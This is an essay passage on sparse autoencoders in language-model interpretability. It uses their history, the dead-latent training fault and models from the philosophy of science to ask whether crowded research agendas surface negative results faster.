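# Crowded research agendas as a route to fast negative results: the case of sparse autoencoders

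## What sparse autoencoders are and how so many groups came to study them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to one concept a person can name, so that the sum shows what the model is representing as it processes a text. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with explaining how a model computes its answers from the numbers inside it. They appeal to AI safety researchers because they might reveal deception or other misbehavior that does not show in the model's outputs.

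Between late 2022 and 2026, SAEs went from a preliminary report on artificial data to the subject of well over a hundred papers, and over the same years researchers found one limit of the method after another. This makes SAEs a useful case for studying how a field should organize its work. Do a method's flaws come to light sooner when many groups study it at once than when a single team works alone? And how much other research do those groups give up to study it? The research given up can be measured in group-years, where one group-year is one research group working for one year. The speed can be measured as a discovery lag, the time from October 2023, when the AI company Anthropic published its first SAE paper, to the first clear report of a given flaw.

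### Mixed neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and often a neuron doesn't stand for any one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and can infer little about what the model is doing from seeing that one is active.

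The leading explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and represent more concepts than it has neurons. Concepts whose directions overlap cause some interference when they occur together, so the arrangement is useful only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, had shown that small networks can learn this arrangement.

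Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but they gave up this approach because the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explained the result with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and divides its probability equally among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, it produces the neuron that fires for both features. One team reached this negative result about its own idea,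 without many other groups working on it.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The alternative was to leave the model as it is and untangle its activations afterwards. An SAE does this with two layers. Write x for the list of activations at one token. The encoder turns x into a second, usually much longer list c:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a learned matrix, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, plus a constant:

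x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ + b′

Each of the m entries in this dictionary is a latent. It has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation cᵢ that varies with the input and is usually zero. Many papers call latents "features", but it is clearer to keep that word for the concepts the model itself is supposed to represent, because researchers dispute whether latents match features.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large set of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

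L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. Training uses no labels. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

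A small example shows what the penalty does. Let x = (3, 4), and let the dictionary hold three directions of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Set λ to 1 and ignore the decoder's constant. The latent activations (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild x exactly, but the first has a loss of 7 and the second a loss of 5, so training moves toward the single latent that points the same way as x. The lowest loss this dictionary allows is 4.75, from the activations (0, 0, 4.5), which rebuild x as (2.7, 3.6) with a squared error of 0.25. An encoder can produce these activations in one step. If the rows of W are the three directions, Wx is (3, 4, 5). Adding offsets of −4, −4 and −0.5 gives (−1, 0, 4.5), and ReLU sets the negative entry to zero.

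The drop from 5 to 4.5 is an example of shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty pulls active latents below their true values. Several groups proposed new training methods in early 2024, and Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, attributed the methods' gains mainly to reduced shrinkage.

Bricken and colleagues chose a plain autoencoder over stronger algorithms, although they knew it was a fairly weak tool for the job, because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover structure from the activations that the model itself cannot use.

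### The standard scores

Researchers report sparsity as the average number of latents active on a token, usually alongside explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces. In the example above, the squared error is 0.25 and the squared length is 25, so explained variance would be 99 percent if the activations averaged zero and every input were reconstructed this well. Real figures are lower. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs with between 1 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. A later essay by agarriga, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, puts the usual explained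 variance at about 80 percent. An SAE that is allowed to use more latents can leave less error, so sparsity trades off against explained variance.

Neither number measures whether a person can understand the latents. For that, researchers use an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent activates. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure from earlier work at OpenAI. A language model reads passages on which the latent activates and describes the latent. A model then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the latent activates on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

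The scores in that paper were modest. The first five latents in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33 (parts of names), −0.11 (actions by a subject or object), 0.55 (the letter W), 0.57 (the number 5, with some names) and 0.19 (legal terms). The argument for SAEs rested on comparison with other methods. With 150 latents or directions per method, SAE latents scored far better overall than the model's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. But the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 one of the statistical methods did about as well, and in the final layer SAEs brought little improvement.

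A linear probe is a much older and simpler tool that answers a narrower question. A researcher collects activations from labeled examples, say harmful and harmless prompts, and fits a direction w and a threshold so that w·x is high for one class and low for the other. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described this in an interview with 80,000 Hours as an ordinary data science problem, since the activations probably contain the information and well-known techniques such as linear regression can extract it efficiently. A probe requires the question and the labels in advance, whereas an SAE is supposed to supply features that also help with questions nobody has thought to ask yet. Where labels exist, a probe is an obvious baseline that an SAE should beat.

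### Why failure is hard to see

SAE users want to know whether the latents match the features that the model actually uses. None of the unsupervised scores tests this directly, because nobody has a list of those features. Experimenters who create artificial data do have such a list, so they can measure how many features an SAE recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment with 128 known features. One common type of SAE recovered 98.4 percent of them when it used 20 latents per input and 23.4 percent when it used 50. Someone who chose too many latents for an SAE on a real language model could not measure this drop, and explained variance would probably look better at the worse setting, since extra latents reduce the error.

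Low reconstruction error cannot show, even in principle, that a dictionary has found the right concepts, because substantially different dictionaries can account for the same activations when concepts are correlated or nested, as they are in language.

Bricken and colleagues, among the pioneers of the method, looked for a single number to guide their work and reported finding none that satisfied them. They tried a measure of total information but dropped it because it did not generally track either interpretability or sparsity. They relied instead on a combination of manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, reconstruction error, and toy models with known answers. Templeton and colleagues still had no gold standard the following May and used the training loss as a useful but imperfect proxy. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, who later built a set of eight tests called SAEBench,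 observed that most earlier work had measured progress by proxies whose practical relevance was unclear.

An SAE could therefore score well on every metric in use and still fail at its purpose. Before anyone could report a negative result, meaning that the method failed a test its users expected it to pass, someone had to devise a test it could fail.

### From one report to a crowd

The surge began with a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on the forum, dates it to 13 December 2022. In the post, an interim report, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture described building artificial activations from 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space. They were slightly surprised that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the directions. Their results on a small language model looked different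 enough from those on the artificial data to need more work, and they published early so that others could pursue the idea in parallel.

Two fuller papers came out in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, whose affiliations included the open research group EleutherAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, published theirs in September, using small public models. Anthropic published its paper on 4 October, on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. The paper supported its claims with detailed examples. For instance, Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which one latent was active. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activations correlated with that latent's at 0.91. Nanda posted an open-source replication, with commentary, 19 days later, by the dates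 on LessWrong.

Researchers still worried that SAEs might not work on a large model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) still described mechanistic interpretability as a small but quickly growing field. In May, Templeton and colleagues reported latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for famous people, errors in code and deception, though many latents in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they almost never activated. Anthropic also briefly released a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up, which made it mention the bridge in every conversation. In June, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their own scaling study, using SAEs that drop the L1 penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active latents on each input.

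Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of computing and engineering, which would have kept most small groups out. Shared tools removed much of that barrier. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up latents and the passages that activate them, launched on 25 March 2024, and SAE-VIS, a package for visualizing latents, followed six days later. In August, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of ready-made SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. A student with one graphics card could now test a claim about SAEs without training one. Later evaluation work, such as *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), cites Gemma Scope. The effect on the literature is visible in Lamsiyah and colleagues' categorization of 138 studies, at least 64 of which used or compared existing dictionaries and did not have a new one as their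 main contribution.

agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the number of excited young researchers Nanda was mentoring. Many of them came through MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52 percent of the presentations by that winter's cohort of 63 scholars featured interpretability, of which SAE projects were a smaller, unstated share. The organizers thought the share for interpretability was too high and planned to reduce it. They noted that a program of that size could unintentionally steer a field they estimated at about 500 technical researchers. Nanda alone has worked with about 60 scholars, according to MATS's mentor profile *Neel Nanda*. Scholars needed little experience, and Nanda's call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by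 me*, mentions that five of the eight scholars in one round had done almost no work in the field before.

By the end of 2024, researchers were already questioning SAEs more. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop, Nanda (2024) called SAEs a big focus of recent work and set out to assess how well they had worked and what their biggest problems were.

### The size of the crowd

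Every figure for the size of the surge is an estimate or measures something slightly different. Lamsiyah and colleagues count the papers most directly. Their categories add up to 1 study for 2023, 18 for 2024, 53 for 2025 and 66 for 2026, with a cutoff in mid-October. They warn against reading this as a growth curve because they count a preprint in the year of its final version, which puts the Cunningham paper of September 2023 in 2024. The survey also concentrates on language processing and includes only work that met its criteria, so the total of 138 is best treated as a lower bound. It does show that many papers still appeared after Google DeepMind's interpretability team stepped back from SAE research in 2025.

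Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop give a sense of how the wider field has grown. The workshop was first held at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024, and its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, expressly welcomed negative results. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) count 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, covering all of mechanistic interpretability, not just sparse autoencoders. The 2026 figure overstates the growth in serious work, since a noticeable share of the submissions looked like low-effort products of AI tools, and the share with a single author rose from 9 to 24 percent over the three years.

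The closest estimate of how many people work on SAEs is in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research agendas, which puts the number working on SAEs and related methods at 50 to 100 full-time equivalents. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that all of technical AI safety employed about 600. If both are roughly right, this one family of methods took up between a twelfth and a sixth of the field. The ten organizations that the analysis classes under interpretability employed about 122 people, not counting Google DeepMind, which it lists under another heading, so 50 to 100 is at least plausible. But the analysis's staff counts are rough, since they are intuitive guesses based on team pages and published output. Assuming five people to a group, 50 to 100 full-time equivalents amount to roughly 10 to 20 group-years of work per year.

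A head count is a weaker guide to how many independent lines of work there were. Shallow Review lists 43 outputs for the agenda, mostly from 2025. Nanda is a coauthor of 12 of them, and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI is a coauthor of another five. About 40 percent of the listed work, including some of the papers most critical of the method, therefore has one of these two senior researchers as a coauthor.

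## Why more groups might find flaws sooner, and when they would not

The case for crowding depends on the number of independent lines of work, because several people searching separately will usually find something sooner than one person would. If they all stop at the first success, they need not do more work in total. Research groups only partly resemble such searchers, and a small model helps show which of the groups' habits matter. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates about SAEs.

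### A waiting-time model

Suppose a method has one flaw, and a group that does nothing but test the method finds the flaw at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that the group succeeds within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the expected wait is 1/λ years. With λ = 1, the group needs a year on average, but it has a 37 percent chance of still searching after one year and a 14 percent chance after two.

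Suppose n groups search independently, each at rate λ, and all stop as soon as one succeeds. Their combined rate is nλ, so the expected wait falls to 1/(nλ). The expected labor is the number of groups times the expected wait, or 1/λ group-years for any n. On average, ten groups would take a tenth as long as one group and do the same total work. In this ideal case, if speed matters, everyone in the field should join the search.

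Few groups spend all their time on tests, however. Most want to extend a method or apply it. If each group spends a share q of its time on testing, the expected wait becomes 1/(nqλ) and the expected labor becomes 1/(qλ) group-years, of which only 1/λ goes into tests.

If λ stays at 1, a single skeptical team with q = 1 takes one year on average to find a flaw and uses one group-year of labor. A crowd of 40 groups with q = 0.05 finds flaws at a combined rate of two per year, so it takes half a year and uses 20 group-years. One of those group-years goes to testing, and the other 19 go to new variants, applications and tools. The crowd needs more than 20 groups to find a flaw sooner than the single skeptical team, and two skeptical teams would match the crowd of 40 with a twentieth of the labor.

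Whether 20 group-years is a lot of effort for a negative result depends on whether the work from the other 19 keeps its value once the flaw is known. If it does, the field spent only one group-year on the negative result and got it as a by-product of other research. If the flaw undermines that work, most of the 20 group-years were wasted.

Combining the two arrangements by adding one full-time skeptical team to the crowd of 40 raises the discovery rate from two to three per year and cuts the expected wait from six months to four. The 41 groups then work about 14 group-years before someone finds the flaw, compared with 20 for the crowd alone. The extra team saves more work than it adds, because a crowded field uses over three group-years in every month of delay.

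### Four complications

Every group has to learn a method before it can test it. If this takes three months of full-time work, the skeptical team waits 1.25 years and uses 1.25 group-years of work, while the crowd waits nine months and uses 30. Finding the flaw sooner now takes more total work even when every team is a full-time skeptic. Forty skeptical teams would wait a little over three months and use 11 group-years, nearly nine times as much as one team. Shared tools such as Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia reduce the learning time.

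Groups may also share blind spots. Suppose each group's approach has a probability b of being unable to reveal the flaw, however long the group looks. With b = 0.5, ten groups with unrelated approaches would all miss the flaw about once in a thousand cases. Ten groups that learned the method from the same tutorial and use the same scores might all miss it in half the cases, and adding an eleventh such group would not help. A single skeptical team with one approach also has a one-in-two chance of missing the flaw, but a crowd can lower that risk by using varied approaches.

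Some failures also go unpublished, because a group that hoped to use a method may move on to another project when the method fails. If the crowd reports only half of the flaws it finds, its expected wait doubles to about a year and its labor doubles to about 40 group-years. It is then no faster than a skeptical team that publishes everything.

Finally, researchers may give up a belief only after m separate negative results, which makes the expected wait m/(nqλ). With m = 4, the crowd takes two years and 80 group-years, while the skeptical team takes four years and four group-years. The ratio of group-years is unchanged, but the crowd now finishes two years sooner rather than six months sooner. If the results must come from different groups, the skeptical team cannot supply all four.

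| Case (λ = 1) | One skeptical team, q = 1 | Crowd of 40, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1 year, 1 group-year | 0.5 years, 20 group-years |
| Three-month start-up for every group | 1.25 years, 1.25 group-years | 0.75 years, 30 group-years |
| Crowd publishes half its failures | 1 year, 1 group-year | about 1 year, about 40 group-years |
| Four results needed, from any source | 4 years, 4 group-years | 2 years, 80 group-years |

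### What makes scientists choose to test

The model treats q as a given, but in a real field it depends on what scientists expect to gain from testing. Philosophers of science have studied a closely related problem, how a community should divide its workers among competing methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. Each chemist has a better chance with the first method, so all of them choose it. If only the second method can work, they never succeed. Kitcher gave each method a chance of success that rises with the number of workers n:

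p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here k measures how strongly the method responds to extra workers, and p is the chance of success with unlimited labor. In the waiting-time model, the chance that n groups find a flaw within t years is 1 − e^(−nqλt), which is Kitcher's expression with k = qλt and p = 1. A blind spot shared by all the groups lowers p to 1 − b.

Suppose that 40 groups can choose between two kinds of test, with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and k = 0.2 for both, and that the two never both succeed, as Kitcher assumed for simplicity. If all 40 groups use the better test, they find the flaw with probability 0.60. Kitcher's formula for the best division puts about 22 groups on the better test and 18 on the other, which raises the probability to 0.88. Once enough groups are running the popular test, another group adds much more by running an unpopular one, because the popular test has almost reached its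 ceiling.

Kitcher's more surprising result was that ambition can divide scientists between methods in nearly the best way. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance at a single prize, some scientists will do better by leaving the crowded method for one with fewer competitors. In the example, 27 scientists settle on one method and 13 on the other, which lowers the chance of success by only about one percentage point compared with the best division.

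This depends on the first few workers being the most productive. Kitcher also considered methods that yield little until they have a critical mass of workers. In his example, a team a tenth of the size needed for full success has less than 3 percent of the full-sized team's chance of succeeding. Testing might be like this if it requires tools that only a large community will build, and a small skeptical team would then do far worse than the waiting-time model predicts. But a large community can also get stuck on one method, because anyone who switched alone would accomplish too little to benefit. Kitcher's remedy was to have laboratory heads who can take their whole group with them when they switch.

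Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly argued that science's existing reward system, which gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, divides labor efficiently among research programs. As Rubin and Schneider explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, scientists weigh a program's odds of success against the credit they can expect from it, so they do not all join the most promising one. Rubin and Schneider object that in practice credit goes to the person most colleagues first associate with a discovery. This gives well-connected scientists an advantage and can make the division of labor less efficient.

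A rule that rewards only the first report suits negative results well if one report is enough, but it gives scientists little reason to produce the other three if the field needs four. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) argued against Kitcher and Strevens that their defense of the priority rule assumes published findings replicate, while the rule systematically discourages anyone from checking. In another paper, Romero proposed a separate profession of "confirmation researchers", whose careers would not depend on getting positive results. These researchers are close to the model's skeptical team, with q near 1.

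The penalty for coming second may be smaller than assumed in this argument. Stein (2021), in work with Ryan Hill, used a public repository of protein structures to identify races between teams in structural biology. The losers were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish than the winners, though they were 18 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 20 percent fewer citations. But a second report that a method fails may be harder to publish than a second solution of a protein's structure, which is still a positive result, so these figures probably overstate the prospects for repeated negative results.

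### When groups copy one another

The groups' rates add up only if the groups search independently, which scientists who read each other's papers don't do. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) describes Kevin Zollman's models of this problem as among the earliest and most influential of their kind. In them, simulated scientists choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far, and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. Scientists arranged in a ring, where each saw the results of only two neighbors, settled on the better method more often than scientists who all saw everyone's results. In the fully connected groups, a run of unlucky results from the better method reached everyone at once, so they all dropped it and nobody produced the results that would have corrected the mistake.

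Zollman gives a historical example of a negative result that was wrong. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and concluded that bacteria cannot live in the human stomach. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers then abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and it returned to favor only after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall took it up around 1980. A field that spreads negative results quickly can also abandon a good idea quickly, and a large, careful study can do more harm than a small one if its method misses something.

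Zollman suggested transient diversity as a cure. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes this as exploring rival theories in parallel for long enough to identify the best one, and then converging on it. Limited communication or stubborn scientists can keep rival theories in contention for a while, but combining the two was harmful in Zollman's simulations because the scientists often failed to agree at all. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* later weakened the case for limiting communication by showing that the advantage of sparse networks does not hold up when the models' settings change. The models therefore give little reason to tell researchers to stop reading one another's papers, but they do give a reason to worry when every group relies on the same few results.

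Real data on independence are scarce because we rarely know which published claims are true. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) addressed this problem by comparing 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles with the results of a large automated experiment. Each claim said that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene, and the experiment had measured the same drug-gene pairs without regard to the literature. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiment found an effect in the same direction.

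They found that two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 percent of the time when the papers shared an author and 88.9 percent of the time when they did not. Independent teams therefore contradicted each other about ten times as often, as one would expect if separate groups are better at exposing errors.

To check whether the disagreement was more than noise, Danchev and colleagues also examined which claims replicated, using 2,493 that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the automated experiment. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims whose supporting papers had the least overlap in authors as for those with the most. The odds were about a third as high in the most centralized communities, where a few people wrote many of the papers, as in the least centralized ones. These figures come from analyzing each factor separately; in a combined analysis,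 centralization and the amount of support accounted for most of the differences. A claim with wide support from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

Two senior researchers between them coauthored about 40 percent of the listed SAE work, which by that standard is a reason to count fewer independent groups than teams. The comparison is loose, though, because a shared coauthor who encourages criticism may have the opposite effect from one who defends a finding.

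The correlation might also have another cause. *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggested that outside laboratories may prefer to follow up results that already look generalizable. Independent confirmation would then correlate with truth without promoting it. Evans replied that laboratories withholding results that contradict their own earlier work seemed much more likely than outsiders knowing in advance which claims are right. Danchev pointed out that papers with shared authors nearly always confirmed each other but agreed less with the automated experiment, and accepted that the findings show an association and not a cause. These replies make selection a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, but they can't rule it out.

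*Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020), a later study of gene interactions, reached a compatible conclusion. It found that the claims most likely to replicate came from socially and institutionally independent research on the same question. At its best, a crowded agenda comes close to this, with many groups working separately on one method. However, two of the three authors also wrote the 2019 paper, so by their own findings, the agreement between the two studies deserves less weight than agreement between independent teams.

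### How many negative results it takes

When a method fails a test, readers have to decide whether the method or the group that tested it is at fault. A newcomer with a badly trained SAE could report a flaw that the method does not have. As more groups run tests, such false alarms become more common.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the size of this effect for medical findings. Let R be the odds that a claim is true before anyone tests it, α the chance that a test supports a false claim, and β the chance that a test misses a true one. If n teams test the claim independently and at least one reports support for it, the probability that the claim is true is

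R(1 − βⁿ) / [R(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

The same formula applies to claims that a method has a certain flaw. Suppose the odds that the flaw is real are 1 to 10, and each team has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real flaw. If only one team looks and reports the flaw, the flaw is real 62 percent of the time. If ten teams look and at least one reports it, that falls to 20 percent. With 40 teams it falls to 10 percent, barely above the 9 percent chance before anyone looked.

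A crowded field can mislead readers even if no team does worse work, because readers see the team that reported a flaw and not the 39 that looked for it and found nothing. In *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009) separated this effect from any decline in the reliability of individual findings. They checked more than 60,000 published statements about which yeast proteins interact against automated experiments. Individual statements about popular proteins were slightly less reliable, but the effect of many teams testing the same interaction was about ten times larger. Together with competition, it was associated with a drop of roughly half in the share of interactions that the experiments confirmed. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledged that some of the drop may reflect real but minor interactions that automated experiments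 miss.

Ioannidis's paper drew criticism for its larger claim. In a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false findings are more common than many people suppose, but called the argument partly circular. They argued that its mathematical model makes even the best studies look like weak evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations allow for evidence of any strength, and that findings in the paper's own examples have anywhere from a 0.1 percent to an 85 percent chance of being true. Tests of an AI method can often be stronger than the medical studies Ioannidis had in mind, because researchers can easily rerun them on the same public model. When they are stronger, α is small and a single report deserves more trust.

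In a more hopeful reply, *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculated how likely a claim is to be true when several teams get the same result. With the odds and error rates used above, a claim supported by at least three of ten teams is true about 90 percent of the time. Their calculation leaves out bias and selective reporting, either of which would lower the figure.

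It also gives a way to estimate m, the number of separate results a field should want. Starting again from odds of 1 to 10, readers need three supporting results out of ten studies to be at least 70 percent sure, but six out of 50. In the waiting-time model, the wait is proportional to m/n, which falls from 0.30 to 0.12. Five times as many groups therefore make the field only about two and a half times as fast, because they also produce more false alarms, and readers need more supporting results to rule those out.

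Crowding can give teams a reason to publish negative results quickly. Ioannidis observed that teams in a competitive field rush to publish their most impressive positive findings, and that a negative result becomes attractive to publish once another team has claimed the opposite in a prestigious journal. Bold claims and refutations then follow each other quickly, a pattern called the Proteus phenomenon, which Ioannidis described as very common in molecular genetics. In the model, a prominent success raises q for everyone else. This helps only with flaws that contradict something a known group has published. A team whose own project fails without contradicting such a claim still has little reason to write it up.

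Whether a criticism persuades people depends on its evidence as well as on how many people report it. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no deterministic theory with hidden variables could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann identified a flaw in it in 1935, but according to Rubin and Schneider few people knew of her criticism and it had no impact. John Bell made the same discovery 29 years later, in 1964, and received the credit. Bell could also point to Bohmian mechanics, a working hidden-variable theory that did not exist in 1935 and was itself a counterexample to the proof. When a critic can offer a demonstration that others can check, m may be as low as 1, and a small team loses much of its disadvantage.

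## Dead latents: a training fault that outside replication helped diagnose

Dead latents are probably the easiest flaw of SAEs to demonstrate, because anyone with a trained SAE can run text through it and count the latents that never activate. Counting them doesn't require a list of the model's true features. Anthropic noticed the problem while training its first SAEs and described it in its first paper. That left other groups little to discover, but they could still help explain why latents die and how to prevent it.

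### Why a latent stops learning

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Write zᵢ for the value that the encoder computes for latent i before applying ReLU. While zᵢ is positive, a small increase in the latent's activation changes the SAE loss at the rate

−2dᵢ·(x − x̂) + λ

The first term is the effect on the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Training strengthens the latent only if dᵢ·(x − x̂) is greater than λ/2, so the latent's direction must account for enough of the error left by the rest of the SAE.

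In the earlier example with x = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the best reconstruction was (2.7, 3.6), which leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4). The rate is −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 for the latent with direction (1, 0), and 0.2 for the one with direction (0, 1). Both rates are positive, so activating either latent would raise the loss, and training pushes both activations down. For the useful latent, with direction (0.6, 0.8), the two terms cancel, so its activation doesn't change.

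When zᵢ is below zero, ReLU returns zero, and would still return zero if the weights were slightly different, so the gradient on the latent's encoder weights is zero for that input. Inputs that activate the latent can still change these weights, but if zᵢ is negative on every input, the latent gets no gradient and is stuck. New latents are especially at risk because they start with random directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any error, so the penalty usually outweighs the first term.

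Removing the penalty does not solve the problem. OpenAI's TopK SAEs have no penalty, but they keep only k latents on each input, and a latent that is never kept also gets no gradient.

### The ultralow density cluster

Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's density, the share of tokens on which it activates. In many of their SAEs the densities formed two clusters, which in one SAE were around one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. They named the less dense one the "ultralow density cluster". Almost none of its latents were interpretable, while almost all of those in the denser cluster were. They thought the ultralow density cluster was an artifact of SAE training and not a property of the language model, but they had not found its source.

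They already had a partial remedy for dead latents, called resampling. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, and made its encoder weights small so that it would activate only weakly at first. This produced more interpretable latents and a lower loss than no resampling, although each round caused a jump in the loss.

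The check was poorly suited to the ultralow cluster. At 8,192 per step, 12,500 steps cover about 100 million activations, so a latent that fires once in 10 million would fire about ten times and count as alive. Bricken and colleagues warned that counting dead latents alone would miss those that were dead for practical purposes. They also found that more latents in the cluster died with longer training.

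Nanda's replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found the same cluster in an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on a different one-layer model. No latent was dead, but about 60 percent activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. In Anthropic's main SAE, which had 4,096 latents, 4 percent were dead and 7 percent were in the ultralow cluster. Nanda suspected that the difference came from the replication's simpler resampling, which just gave latents new random weights. In Nanda's SAE, the rare latents accounted for only about one percentage point of the score for preserving the language model's performance.

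Nanda then found that the rare latents had nearly identical encoder directions. For 97.5 percent of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average direction was above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. One input activated 95 percent of them. Their decoder directions, however, had almost nothing in common. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, had a cluster with nearly the same average encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as evidence that the direction reflected something true about the language model, contrary to Anthropic's view. Forcing the encoder weights to be perpendicular to that direction didn't solve the problem, because another cluster formed around a new direction.

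A commenter on Nanda's post proposed that the rare latents were still dying. Training pushes a useless latent to activate as rarely as possible. The encoder direction that best achieves this has nearly all the data on its inactive side, so every useless latent should drift toward it. This would explain why the direction recurred across random starts and why nobody could interpret it. It would also explain the second cluster, since more than one direction can keep a latent almost always inactive. But if training were pushing the rare latents toward inactivity, they should also have had large negative offsets, and in Nanda's SAE their offsets were no more negative than those of the other latents.

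In February 2024 three researchers at Anthropic published an explanation that built on Nanda's finding and could also account for the missing offsets. Some neurons in the language model are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the SAE subtracts a learned constant from its input, it receives a nearly fixed, nonzero value from each of these neurons. If that value is −0.2, a latent with a weight of 5 on the neuron has 1 subtracted from zᵢ on every input, just as if its offset were lower by 1. When training reduces the activation of a useless latent, it builds up such weights and shrinks the others toward zero. All the useless latents therefore end up with most of their weight on the same few neurons, so they point the same way.

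On this account, both earlier interpretations were partly right. The direction depended on the language model, because it depended on which neurons were nearly constant, but the cluster came from SAE training. Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty was killing latents before they learned a useful direction.

### Ghost grads

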